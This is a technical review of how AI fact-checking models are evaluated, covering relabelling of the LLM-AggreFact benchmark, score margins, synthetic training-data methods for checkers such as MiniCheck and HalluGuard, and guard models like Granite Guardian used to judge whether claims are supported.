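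3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these items together with the model's reasoning. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

An item counted as mislabelled if both readers thought the model was right and saw nothing debatable, and as a model error if both thought the model was wrong and saw nothing debatable. All other items counted as ambiguous. The readers agreed on only 52.4% of the items in the first round, so they rechecked many of the disagreements to correct slips. The final count was 117 mislabelled items, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors.

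The researchers sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause. In 38%, the document was incomplete or indirect, which they call contextual ambiguity. For example, one document describes a fashion photographer named Richardson who is known for provocative pictures, and the claim is about *Terry* Richardson. The description fits him, but the document doesn't establish that it is about him. Another 30% were linguistic, because a word or sentence had more than one reasonable reading. In 20%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, and in 10%, on how much rounding to allow. The remaining few fitted none of these categories.

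Correcting the 117 labels and removing the 159 ambiguous items produced CLEARFACTS, a test set of 1,590 items. The ambiguous items kept their original labels and became a separate set, GRAYFACTS.

Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". The shift was largest in AggreFact-CNN, where cleaning took the sample from 47 supported and 47 unsupported summaries to 62 supported and 21 unsupported. At least 26 of the 47 "unsupported" labels were therefore wrong or debatable. If the full test set is similar, the roughly 56 summaries that can decide first place on the leaderboard are also among the least reliably labelled.

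### How the ranking moved

The next table gives macro F1 for the nine models that Seo and colleagues ranked. MiniCheck 7B is a specialised checker, newer than the models in the *MiniCheck* paper. The others are general models given a zero-shot prompt, and the two marked "R1" were trained further on the output of R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous items only |
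|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7th) | 79.5 (7th) | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8th) | 78.1 (8th) | 8.2 |
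| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

After the cleaning, MiniCheck 7B fell from second place to fifth and o1 rose from third to second. These ranks mean little, since the models in fourth, fifth and sixth place are within half a point of each other. The gap between the two models is more informative. MiniCheck 7B went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind it. Roughly two points of that change come from dropping the ambiguous items, on which MiniCheck 7B did much better, and the rest from correcting the labels.

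The result also depends on which datasets are in the sample. Hover and CoverBench make up a third of CLEARFACTS, and MiniCheck 7B is weak on both. On the part taken from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck 7B still beat o1 after cleaning, by 86.7 to 85.4. The study shows that MiniCheck 7B's lead would probably shrink on a corrected LLM-AggreFact, but not that o1 would overtake it.

On the ambiguous items, o1 scores only 9.4, much worse than a coin toss and lower than the small Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues suspect that the source datasets follow different conventions for borderline cases. That may contribute, but the way they chose the items is a simpler explanation. An item could enter GRAYFACTS only if at least one of the four selecting models had disagreed with its label. General models tend to make similar judgements, so most of them were bound to disagree with most of these labels. With the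 zero-shot prompt, nearly all of them called the great majority of the items supported. MiniCheck 7B, which took no part in the selection, called only 56% supported, so it matched more of the original labels. A high score on GRAYFACTS therefore mostly indicates that a model differs from the four selectors, and is poor evidence of skill.

There is better evidence that these items are hard to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, which were not used to select them, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of CLEARFACTS but only 69.2% of GRAYFACTS.

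### The models' part in the selection

Using models to select which labels to recheck could also bias the cleaned set. If a label was wrong but matched the verdicts of all four models, nobody rechecked it. Every correction moved a label towards the verdict of at least one of the four. This could favour models that tend to give similar verdicts, such as o1, which comes from the same developer as two of them. MiniCheck 7B isn't fully independent either, since Llama 3.1 405B generated much of its training data.

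The human readers may not have removed this bias, because they saw the model's reasoning before they decided, and a fluent argument can make a doubtful verdict look right. Their instructions also encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help, while warning them not to trust it fully.

As precautions, Seo and colleagues had people make the final decision on every inspected item and left the four selecting models out of the ranking. The people sided against the model in 68 clear cases. Seo and colleagues say that preliminary experiments found few problems among the uninspected items, but they give no figures. A stronger test would be to have people label a random sample of those 1,405 items without seeing any model's reasoning.

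Together, the mislabelled and ambiguous items are about 16% of the sample. The researchers warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the sample and had not inspected all of it. Removing vague claims beforehand and leaving most items unread would make the figure too low. Balancing the labels, however, probably makes it too high for datasets such as AggreFact-CNN, where unsupported claims had most of the faulty labels but are rare in the full data.

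### Equal scores, different verdicts

Even with perfect labels, average scores would not show how much two checkers disagree about individual claims. Godbole and Jia compared five checkers on the development portion of LLM-AggreFact, dividing RAGTruth into its four parts to make 14 datasets. MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%. But on five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both.

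The two also made different kinds of error. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck 7B accepted 53% and caught 67%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. An editor who wants to miss as few errors as possible would prefer MiniCheck 7B here, and one who wants fewer false alarms would prefer GPT-4 Turbo.

Such differences matter even more when a checker's verdicts are used to estimate how often another model makes things up. In the output of one system that summarised interviews, human annotators marked 19.2% of sentences as unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo marked 6.3%, and a small checker from the *MiniCheck* paper marked 31.4%, although the two had nearly equal balanced accuracy on that dataset. The gap was wider for whole summaries. Human annotators marked at least one sentence as unsupported in 49% of them, GPT-4 Turbo in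 19%, and the small checker in 79%.

Checkers were also unreliable at ranking systems, which a checker can do correctly even when it gets the rate wrong. Godbole and Jia tested whether each checker agreed with the human labels on which pairs of systems differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong on average, and MiniCheck 7B got 20%. These errors were fairly mild, since no checker identified the significantly worse system as the better one.

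Tuning a checker for balanced accuracy can make its estimates of error rates worse. Godbole and Jia set MiniCheck 7B's threshold using one system's labelled output, then used the checker to estimate the other systems' error rates. On news summaries from RAGTruth, the estimates were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points before tuning. This rose to 14.8 points with the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy, and fell to 1.9 with the one that gave the most accurate error rate.

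All five checkers also relied heavily on shared wording, as GPT-3.5 had in the tests by Luo and colleagues. When an unsupported sentence in a summary or long answer repeated many of the document's two-word sequences, the checkers caught it only about half the time. They were more likely to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document heavily. Checkers with short input limits must split a long document into pieces, and they could reject a claim that drew on several pieces because no single piece supported all of it.

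Godbole and Jia assumed that the human labels were accurate, and acknowledged that this could affect their results. The relabelling study suggests that it does, since the number of unsupported sentences in its sample of interview summaries fell from 50 to 31 after the labels were corrected. The true error rate of the system above may therefore be lower than 19.2%, which would make GPT-4 Turbo's estimate more accurate and the small checker's less accurate. The finding about disagreement between two checkers is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

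### How large a difference has to be

Part of any gap between two checkers' scores comes from which claims happened to be in the test. Hobbs and Hinson estimated this effect by resampling the test claims 10,000 times. Their system's average score of 79.51 had a 95% interval from 78.47 to 80.53, and they conclude that a gap of a point or less may not be informative.

Comparing two checkers claim by claim is more precise, because both are tested on the same hard items. Hobbs and Hinson did this and found that their system led one of the models it uses by 1.66 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 2.53. With claim-by-claim verdicts on the full test set, a lead of about one point can be real. With only two published averages, the lead needs to be about 1.5 points, assuming that both averages are equally uncertain. The six highest averages on the leaderboard in November 2026 ranged from 77.8 to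 79.5, so even first and sixth place were barely distinguishable.

Scores on smaller test sets have wider margins of error. On the 1,590 items of CLEARFACTS, a score in the low 80s has a margin of about two points either way, and two separately measured scores must differ by about 2.6 points to be distinguishable. On AggreFact-CNN alone, which has about 56 unsupported summaries, the margin is six or seven points either way.

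These margins cover only sampling error. Wrong labels are a separate source of error, and adding more claims labelled in the same way doesn't reduce it. Cleaning the data moved the gap between o1 and MiniCheck 7B by 4.9 points and cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over o1 from 3.3 points to 0.6. On uncorrected labels, then, a lead of less than about five points between a general model and a specialised checker is provisional, as is a lead of less than about three points between two general models. Both thresholds are rough because they come from a single study, in which language models chose the labels to recheck.

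## Models trained only to check claims

MiniCheck 7B is much smaller than most of the general models it competes with, so its training probably accounts for much of its score. People have labelled only a limited number of real errors, and most of that data is reserved for testing, so developers of specialised checkers have language models write the training examples. These checkers differ mainly in how their developers produce the examples and what the checkers learn from them.

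### Claims that need several facts

*MiniCheck* argues that earlier checkers overlooked some of the facts in a claim and couldn't combine information from different sentences. An interview about airline delays shows both problems. A guest accepts that airlines can't control the weather but thinks they can control their labour problems. A summary then states that airlines blame both and that experts disagree. This claim contains four facts, and one is wrong, because the guest did not disagree about the weather. A checker has to separate that fact from the others and find the guest's short aside, "Weather, I understand."

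To teach this, the researchers created examples in which each fact depends on two sentences. They began with claims written by people:

1. GPT-3.5 split each claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 wrote a document that included all of these sentences but did not state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 wrote further documents, each with one of the sentences left out. It also checked whether the remaining sentence and the other facts still established the missing fact, and the researchers dropped the cases where they did.
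5. The researchers recombined the facts into shorter claims and paired these with the same documents. A claim with *l* facts gives 2<sup>*l*</sup> − 1 combinations.

One example is the claim that Apple's shares hit a record and that the company was worth $900 billion. A document might support the second fact with two sentences, one giving the number of shares as 5 billion and the other giving the price of each as $180. Without the share price, the document still supports the claim about the record, but not the $900 billion value or the full claim. A model trained on such pairs of documents and claims can't succeed by learning which claims sound plausible, because the same claim is supported by one document and not by another.

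The method also makes the labels more reliable, because GPT-4 only answers questions about a few sentences at a time. This is easier than judging a whole document against a whole claim, which is the task the small model is learning.

These documents are artificial, so the researchers also started from documents written by people. They divided each one into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. They then deleted each sentence of a part in turn and checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts, which sometimes support it indirectly.

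The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The training data also included 21,000 examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset whose writers tried to fool a model, limited to those that did. Adding more ANLI examples did not help. The best of the resulting models, a version of Google's Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4 scored 75.3%, Claude 3 Opus 74.1% and AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker, 70.4%.

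Another Flan-T5 model of the same size, trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples, scored only 61.4%. The 13-point difference must come from the training data, though both the synthetic examples and the choice of ANLI examples could have contributed.

The model had learned to check several facts at once, so splitting claims beforehand did not help it. When the researchers divided each claim into facts and required support for all of them, its score fell by 1.4 points, while GPT-4's rose by 0.3. Rewriting claims to make sense on their own did not help either. Splitting can still show which part of a sentence failed the check, which these checkers' scores don't show.

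### Larger and smaller versions

Bespoke Labs followed with MiniCheck 7B in 2024, starting from a general model, InternLM 2.5, and using Llama 3.1 405B instead of GPT-4 to write the synthetic data. PromptLayer's *Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* lists the same mixture as before, 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones, but Seo and colleagues report 14,000 ANLI examples and 21,000 synthetic ones. According to LLM-AggreFact, the model's score is due to the company's data curation, which is proprietary. Without a score for InternLM 2.5 on the same test, it is hard to tell how much the data contributed and how much the base model did.

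Other developers have kept to small *encoders*, models that read the document and claim together and output a score instead of text. AlignScore is one, as are two of the models in *MiniCheck*, which have about 355 million parameters and scored 72.6% and 72.7%. One of these two is AlignScore trained further on the 14,000 synthetic examples, which raised its score by 2.3 points.

FactCG, an encoder from 2025 with 0.4 billion parameters, scores 77.2% on the current eleven datasets, according to *Benchmarks*, a page published by the software developer Anulum. The *MiniCheck* encoder scored 72.6% on ten. FactCG's developers used graphs to build its training data of *multi-hop* claims, which a checker can verify only by linking several pieces of information. Both encoders use the same base model, DeBERTa-large, so better training data may explain most of the difference. But Anulum ranks its own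 product, which runs FactCG, below GPT-4o in the same list, so users may not get the published accuracy in practice.

Two other well-known checkers are harder to compare with the rest. Bergeron and colleagues report that Lynx, released in 2024 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but they don't include it in their LLM-AggreFact comparison. Vectara uses its own checker, HHEM, to rank language models by how often their summaries include unsupported material. Hobbs and Hinson quote the October 2026 ranking, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. Godbole and Jia found that checkers of similar accuracy can give very different error rates for the same text, so another checker could give different figures.

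### Learning from preferred answers

*MiniCheck*'s models learned from examples with a correct label. HalluGuard, the 2025 checker by Bergeron and colleagues, learned from preference pairs instead. Each answer in a pair contains reasoning, a verdict and a justification that cites the document. The researchers built the pairs in these steps:

1. They sampled 250,000 English web pages and removed unsafe, low-quality, very short and repetitive ones, which left 86,024.
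2. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, such as a report or a dialogue, so that the checker would not see only web prose.
3. The same model wrote one claim for each page. Half of the 86,024 claims were meant to be supported, a quarter contradicted and a quarter absent from the document.
4. Qwen3-32B and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B each answered, and the researchers marked the larger model's answer as the better one.
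5. They removed every pair in which Qwen3-32B's verdict differed from the intended label, leaving 83,020.
6. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 compared the two answers without knowing which was marked as better. The researchers kept the 75,360 pairs for which both chose the larger model's answer.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on these pairs with odds ratio preference optimisation. In its standard form, the method minimises

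$$-\log P(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

*x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the better answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the worse one, and *P* the model's average probability per token. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the better answer more likely. The second raises the odds of the better answer relative to the worse one.

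Two language-processing experts compared the answers in 100 pairs without knowing which answer was marked as better. They agreed on 75 pairs, and in 71 of those they preferred the marked answer. The pairs seem sound, but their claims are probably too easy. Qwen3-32B's verdict matched the intended label for 96.5% of the synthetic claims, whereas its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact is 77.6%. Step 5 then removed the remaining 3.5%, which would have included both mislabelled claims and the hardest ones.

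Bergeron and colleagues also tested what each part of the method contributed. When they replaced preference training with ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell from 75.7% to 48.1%, and they conclude that preference training is crucial. But 48.1% is below the 50% expected from guessing and far below the 73.8% that Qwen3-4B scored with no extra training. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned model may often have given answers that the scoring program couldn't read, since any deviation from the required format counted as an error. *MiniCheck*'s models did well with ordinary fine-tuning, so preference training can't be essential.

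Turning off HalluGuard's reasoning lowered its score to 67.6%. Seo and colleagues' checker, which was trained to answer both with and without reasoning, did equally well either way. HalluGuard's score may therefore have dropped because it was used differently from how it was trained. Leaving out step 6 lowered the score by only 0.4 points, which is too little to show that the step helps.

HalluGuard's justifications are its clearest advantage over a checker that returns only a number. GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence and consistency, and they scored within 0.05 of those by Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger. The verdicts still need review. On RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 unsupported claims and missed 282, but it also flagged 1,396 supported ones. Nearly three in five of its warnings were false alarms, partly because fewer than 8% of the dataset's claims are unsupported.

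### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

The next table shows average balanced accuracy on the eleven datasets. Most scores come from the public leaderboard, which used a zero-shot prompt for the general models. Anulum lists the FactCG score. Bergeron and colleagues did their own tests of HalluGuard and the Qwen3 models, with reasoning and their own prompt.

| Model | Year | Type | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
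| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | General | 32 billion | 77.6 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 2024 | Specialised | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | General | Undisclosed | 77.2 |
| FactCG | 2025 | Specialised | 0.4 billion | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | General | Undisclosed | 75.9 |
| HalluGuard | 2025 | Specialised | 4 billion | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | General | 405 billion | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | General | 4 billion | 73.8 |
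| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | General | 8 billion | 70.3 |

The top four are too close to rank, and even the two-point gap between Qwen3-32B and HalluGuard could change if the labels were corrected. Still, a specialised checker can match a much larger general model on this test. Among models of similar size, the specialised ones are clearly ahead. MiniCheck 7B scores 7.1 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, though some of that gap may come from their different base models.

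MiniCheck 7B also scores three points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, the model that wrote its synthetic training data. This could be because the larger model, like GPT-4 in the original method, mostly had to answer questions that were easier than the final task. HalluGuard, by contrast, learned from Qwen3-32B's verdicts and reasoning and scored 1.9 points lower than that model.

The zero-shot prompt probably disadvantages most of the general models, given how much worked examples helped in the tests by Seo and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be an exception, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was.

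### How the lead changes with the dataset

MiniCheck 7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 0.2 points on average, but by up to 6.3 points on single datasets.

| Dataset | MiniCheck 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 83.0 | 77.7 | +5.3 |
| ClaimVerify | 75.3 | 71.4 | +3.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 77.8 | 75.1 | +2.7 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 76.0 | 73.4 | +2.6 |
| LFQA | 86.7 | 85.6 | +1.1 |
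| FactCheck-GPT | 77.7 | 77.8 | −0.1 |
| REVEAL | 88.0 | 89.1 | −1.1 |
| ExpertQA | 59.2 | 60.9 | −1.7 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 65.5 | 67.6 | −2.1 |
| RAGTruth | 84.0 | 86.1 | −2.1 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 78.3 | 84.6 | −6.3 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. The margin of error for the gap between two separately measured scores is about six points on WiCE, which has only 358 claims, and about five on MeetingBank. Claude's lead on MeetingBank's council meeting summaries is therefore probably real, but MiniCheck 7B's lead on WiCE's Wikipedia sentences is less certain.

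General models often did better than specialised checkers on MeetingBank. Mistral Large 2 scored 84.2 and Qwen3-32B 82.2, compared with 77.0 for HalluGuard and 77.3 for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model. GPT-4o had only a small lead, at 79.8. Specialised checkers did better on ClaimVerify, which contains sentences from AI search engines. The same MiniCheck model scored 74.6 and HalluGuard 73.6, while GPT-4 scored 67.6 and GPT-4o 69.0. Qwen3-32B scored 73.3, almost as high as HalluGuard.

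On WiCE, GPT-4 beat the small MiniCheck model by 80.4 to 72.2, so MiniCheck 7B's lead over Claude there doesn't show that specialised checkers are generally stronger.

Document length might explain the results on council meetings, since the synthetic documents in *MiniCheck* averaged fewer than 200 words. But MiniCheck 7B did slightly better than Claude on interviews, which are also long conversations. A team choosing a checker learns more from the dataset closest to its own documents than from the overall average, if that dataset has enough claims.

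### The same model before and after training

Comparing two different models mixes the effect of specialised training with the effects of size, base model and prompt. The following results allow a cleaner comparison of the same model before and after training.

| Base model | Training added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 14,000 synthetic examples from *MiniCheck* | 70.4 | 72.7 |
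| Qwen3-4B | 75,360 preference pairs (HalluGuard) | 73.8 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ANLI examples | 67.2 | 81.1 |

The first two rows give balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, with ten and eleven datasets respectively. The third gives macro F1 on CLEARFACTS, Seo and colleagues' corrected test set, so its scores can't be compared directly with the others.

Llama 3.1 8B, which was poor at the task to begin with, improved by far the most with training. Nine worked examples in the prompt had raised its score to 73.9, a gain about half as large as that from fine-tuning on 57,000 ANLI examples. Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason before answering, and AlignScore was already a checker, so both probably had less to gain.

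HalluGuard's average improvement of 1.9 points over Qwen3-4B is also very uneven. It gained 11.2 points on WiCE and 8.8 on ClaimVerify, but its gains and losses on the other nine datasets averaged out to a gain of about 0.1 points. Its score on RAGTruth, which Bergeron and colleagues considered especially relevant to their work, rose only from 83.7 to 84.0, and its score on AggreFact-CNN fell from 64.9 to 61.1.

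HalluGuard's preference training seems to have corrected a particular weakness instead of improving the model's judgement generally. The model may have become better at rejecting sentences that are only partly supported, which would matter for dense Wikipedia sentences and cited search answers. The published averages can't confirm this, because they don't separate missed errors from false alarms. Some of the gain could also come from following the required output format more reliably.

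### Claims that take several steps

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined the reasoning needed to check claims in several datasets and found that LLM-AggreFact mainly requires finding the relevant passage and matching it to the claim. Few items require a checker to combine several sentences or work through a series of steps, so the average score mostly reflects a narrower skill than it appears to. On mathematical claims, a specialised checker with 7 billion parameters and a compact model built by the researchers both did little better than guessing.

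Seo and colleagues found a similar weakness on Hover, whose claims draw on several documents, and on CoverBench, where a checker may have to find several figures in a table and compare or calculate with them. The results table gives macro F1 scores after the researchers corrected the labels. The general models received nine worked examples.

| Model | SciFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
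| o1 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ANLI | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ClearCheck | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

On CoverBench, MiniCheck 7B scored 15.8 points below o1, far more than chance would explain in a set of 238 claims. The worked examples given to o1 did not cause the gap, because o1 scored even higher without them. Size alone is also unlikely to explain it, since MiniCheck 7B can match far larger models when a claim closely follows a passage. However, its training data is mostly short prose and contains little that resembles a financial table.

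To find out whether better data would help, Seo and colleagues trained another checker, ClearCheck, on synthetic claims that connect several documents. Their program starts with a Wikipedia article and has a language model extract a fact, write a question about it and answer the question from another article. In their example, the first article is about computers, and the fact is that computers can execute programs. The question is what a computer program is, and the answer, from the second article, is a set of instructions in a programming language.

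Repeating this produces a chain of facts, each with its source. Llama 3.1 405B turns the chain into a claim, such as one that computers can execute instructions in a programming language. To create unsupported examples, the program removes some of the articles or changes a detail in the claim. Removing articles resembles *MiniCheck*'s removal of sentences, except that the evidence is spread across different documents.

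ClearCheck is Llama 3.1 8B trained on 57,000 ANLI examples and 25,200 multi-hop claims. Compared with training on the ANLI examples alone, adding the multi-hop claims raised the score by 5.4 points on Hover and 7.5 on CoverBench, but by only 0.3 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets and 1.0 on SciFact. The overall score rose from 81.1 to 83.8.

The gains on Hover and CoverBench are each within the margin of error for two separate measurements, and the overall gain is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. But the gains appear where the training should have helped, so chance is a less likely explanation. Hover closely resembles the new training data, since both link facts across Wikipedia articles, and ClearCheck beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on it. On CoverBench, ClearCheck was still 5.3 points behind Llama and 9.1 behind o1. Training on linked prose seems to have transferred only partly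 to CoverBench's tables and calculations.

More training data of the right kind might close the remaining gap, but developers would have to predict which kinds of claim their users will check. General models have broader training, which probably included arithmetic, tables and code. For checking a financial report, that training matters more than a tied score on LLM-AggreFact.

### The decision models of 2026

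By November 2026, the top models on the leaderboard were of a newer kind that Hobbs and Hinson call *decision models*. A user supplies some text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing prose. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes one called Jev, which takes "typed questions" and returns structured answers that other software can use directly.

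Decision models can also route customer requests or apply a policy, for instance, so they are not strictly specialised checkers, but they are built in similar ways. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3* adds a small set of weights to the general model Qwen3.5-9B, much as HalluGuard does to Qwen3-4B. Cloudflare's *clef*, which anyone can download, accepts images as well as text.

The top model on the leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters, about four times as many as MiniCheck 7B, and scored about two points higher. Its largest gain was on RAGTruth, where it scored 90.5 and MiniCheck 7B scored 84.0, but it scored 2.7 points lower than MiniCheck 7B on interview summaries. Clef scored 79.0 overall, Perplexity's Decider and Jev both scored 78.7, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra scored 78.5.

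Scores on some datasets have hardly changed in two years. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the six leading systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0 and 60.6. Labelling errors may be holding scores down. In the sample checked by Seo and colleagues, at least 21 of the 50 ExpertQA items labelled unsupported had wrong or debatable labels. On AggreFact-CNN, the tiny FactCG scored 70.1, higher than any of those six systems, but the dataset has so few unsupported summaries that the lead may be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson warn that any recent model may have been trained on the benchmark's public labels.

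### General models of 2026 on the same claims

Hobbs and Hinson compared two decision models with a general frontier model on 2,992 claims from the LLM-AggreFact test set. They did not name any of the three. Each model read the whole document and claim once, with the same instruction.

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
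| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |

The gap between the general model and decision model A is about one point, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The models differ much more in strictness. The general model missed about a fifth of unsupported claims, while the decision models missed about a third, but the general model also wrongly rejected about twice as many supported claims as they did.

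*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found the same pattern with named models. It tested Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set, 45 from each dataset. GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%. The 95% interval for the difference was about five points either way. Jev's score differed by 0.8 points between two runs on the same claims, more than the gap between the two models.

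Yet Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra only 14.1%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The models gave different verdicts on 15.2% of all claims, with Jev right in 41 of these cases and GPT-6 Astra in 34. The two studies may not be independent evidence, because the models that Hobbs and Hinson kept secret could include these two.

Both studies suggest that recent general models are better at finding a single error in a long summary. On AggreFact-CNN, the unnamed general model scored 75.0 on the sampled claims, while the decision models scored 67.1 and 65.8 on the full dataset. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8 on its small sample and Jev scored 48.7. Neither result is precise, and the second sample included only seven unsupported summaries. The unnamed general model did not have the same advantage on WiCE, where it scored 80.7 on its sample and decision model A scored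 85.8 on the full dataset.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.8%, compared with 77.4% for MiniCheck 7B on the test set, but this does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is worse. Jev scored 78.7 on the leaderboard and 73.3 in this test, so the claims here were probably harder or the prompt less suitable. Do Rosario and Atef also told GPT-6 Astra to answer without any written reasoning. At its lower effort setting, no internal reasoning was reported for 407 of the 495 claims. The higher setting raised the median to only 21 reasoning tokens and the score by 0.3 points, so it was a weak test of longer reasoning.

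The researchers ran the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model on the same claims but excluded it because it scored far below the others and they couldn't rule out a fault in their own version. Hobbs and Hinson did not run a specialised checker separately on their sample. On the full test set, the latest comparison between named general models and models trained only to check claims therefore covers the 2024 and 2025 generation, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on one side and MiniCheck 7B, FactCG and HalluGuard on the other. On harder multi-step claims, the latest comparison is between o1 and ClearCheck.

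## Safety guard models as claim checkers

IBM's Granite Guardian, a guard model that checks whether claims are supported as well as whether text is harmful, scores nearly as high as MiniCheck 7B on LLM-AggreFact. This could mean that learning to recognise harm helps a model recognise unsupported claims, but there could also be a simpler explanation.

### What guard models learn

Most guard models are trained on prompts and responses labelled for harm. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models, tested 18 of them, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma families. Llama Guard builds on successive Llama models. It compares a prompt or response with a list of risk categories and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". ShieldGemma builds on Gemma 2 and covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.

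A wrong date fits none of these categories, so if a chatbot misreports when a film came out, the correct label for its response is "safe". A "safe" label is therefore not evidence that a claim is supported. A response can also be supported but unsafe, such as an accurate summary of a bomb-making manual.

Users can define their own categories for some guards. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues note in *Granite Guardian* (2024) that ShieldGemma's template can take new definitions, so a user could enter a definition of an unsupported claim and use the model as a checker. They did not try this. They compared Granite Guardian with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma only on harm, and with specialised checkers on support, so their results do not show how well a guard trained only on harm would judge support.

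In detecting harm, the larger Granite Guardian had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.841 for the best Llama Guard and 0.772 for the best ShieldGemma. The comparison puts ShieldGemma at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave it only its "dangerous content" policy but tested it on every kind of harm. In this test, its two smaller versions caught only 26% to 28% of the harmful texts and rarely flagged harmless ones. But Wu and colleagues found that the same two versions wrongly flagged safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text. A guard's strictness therefore depends heavily on the test and probably also on the policy in its prompt.

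### How Granite Guardian learns about support

Padhi and colleagues, most of them at IBM, trained Granite Guardian to detect harm and three faults in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The documents may be irrelevant to the question, the answer may not address the question, or the answer may include something that the documents contradict or don't mention. They call the last fault a lack of *groundedness*, which corresponds to a verdict of "unsupported".

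People labelled only the harm examples. Three annotators independently judged each of about 10,000 prompts and responses, using categories such as bias, violence and profanity. None of the categories concerned support. For that, the researchers used existing datasets and a language model:

1. They took questions, documents and correct answers from two question-answering datasets, HotPotQA and SQuAD 2.0. The correct answers became the supported examples.
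2. They asked a language model to write a wrong answer to each question using material from the document. These became the unsupported examples.
3. They added sentence pairs from two entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

The prompt for the second step includes a worked example with two short articles. According to one, the American folk singer Peggy Seeger has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to Ewan MacColl. According to the other, MacColl's real name was James Henry Miller. The question is what nationality Miller's wife was. "American" is the supported answer and "British" the unsupported one. To choose correctly, a checker has to connect the two names and not infer British nationality from living in Britain.

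This method produces plausible errors, but they mostly distort something in the document, whereas many real errors add something the document never mentions, like the earlier claim about demand for the iPhone X. The entailment datasets may have filled this gap, because they include neutral pairs, in which the first sentence neither confirms nor contradicts the second. However, the paper doesn't specify how the researchers labelled those pairs or how many support examples they used in total.

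They then put all the harm and support examples into the same format and used them to fine-tune two instruction-tuned Granite 3.0 models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

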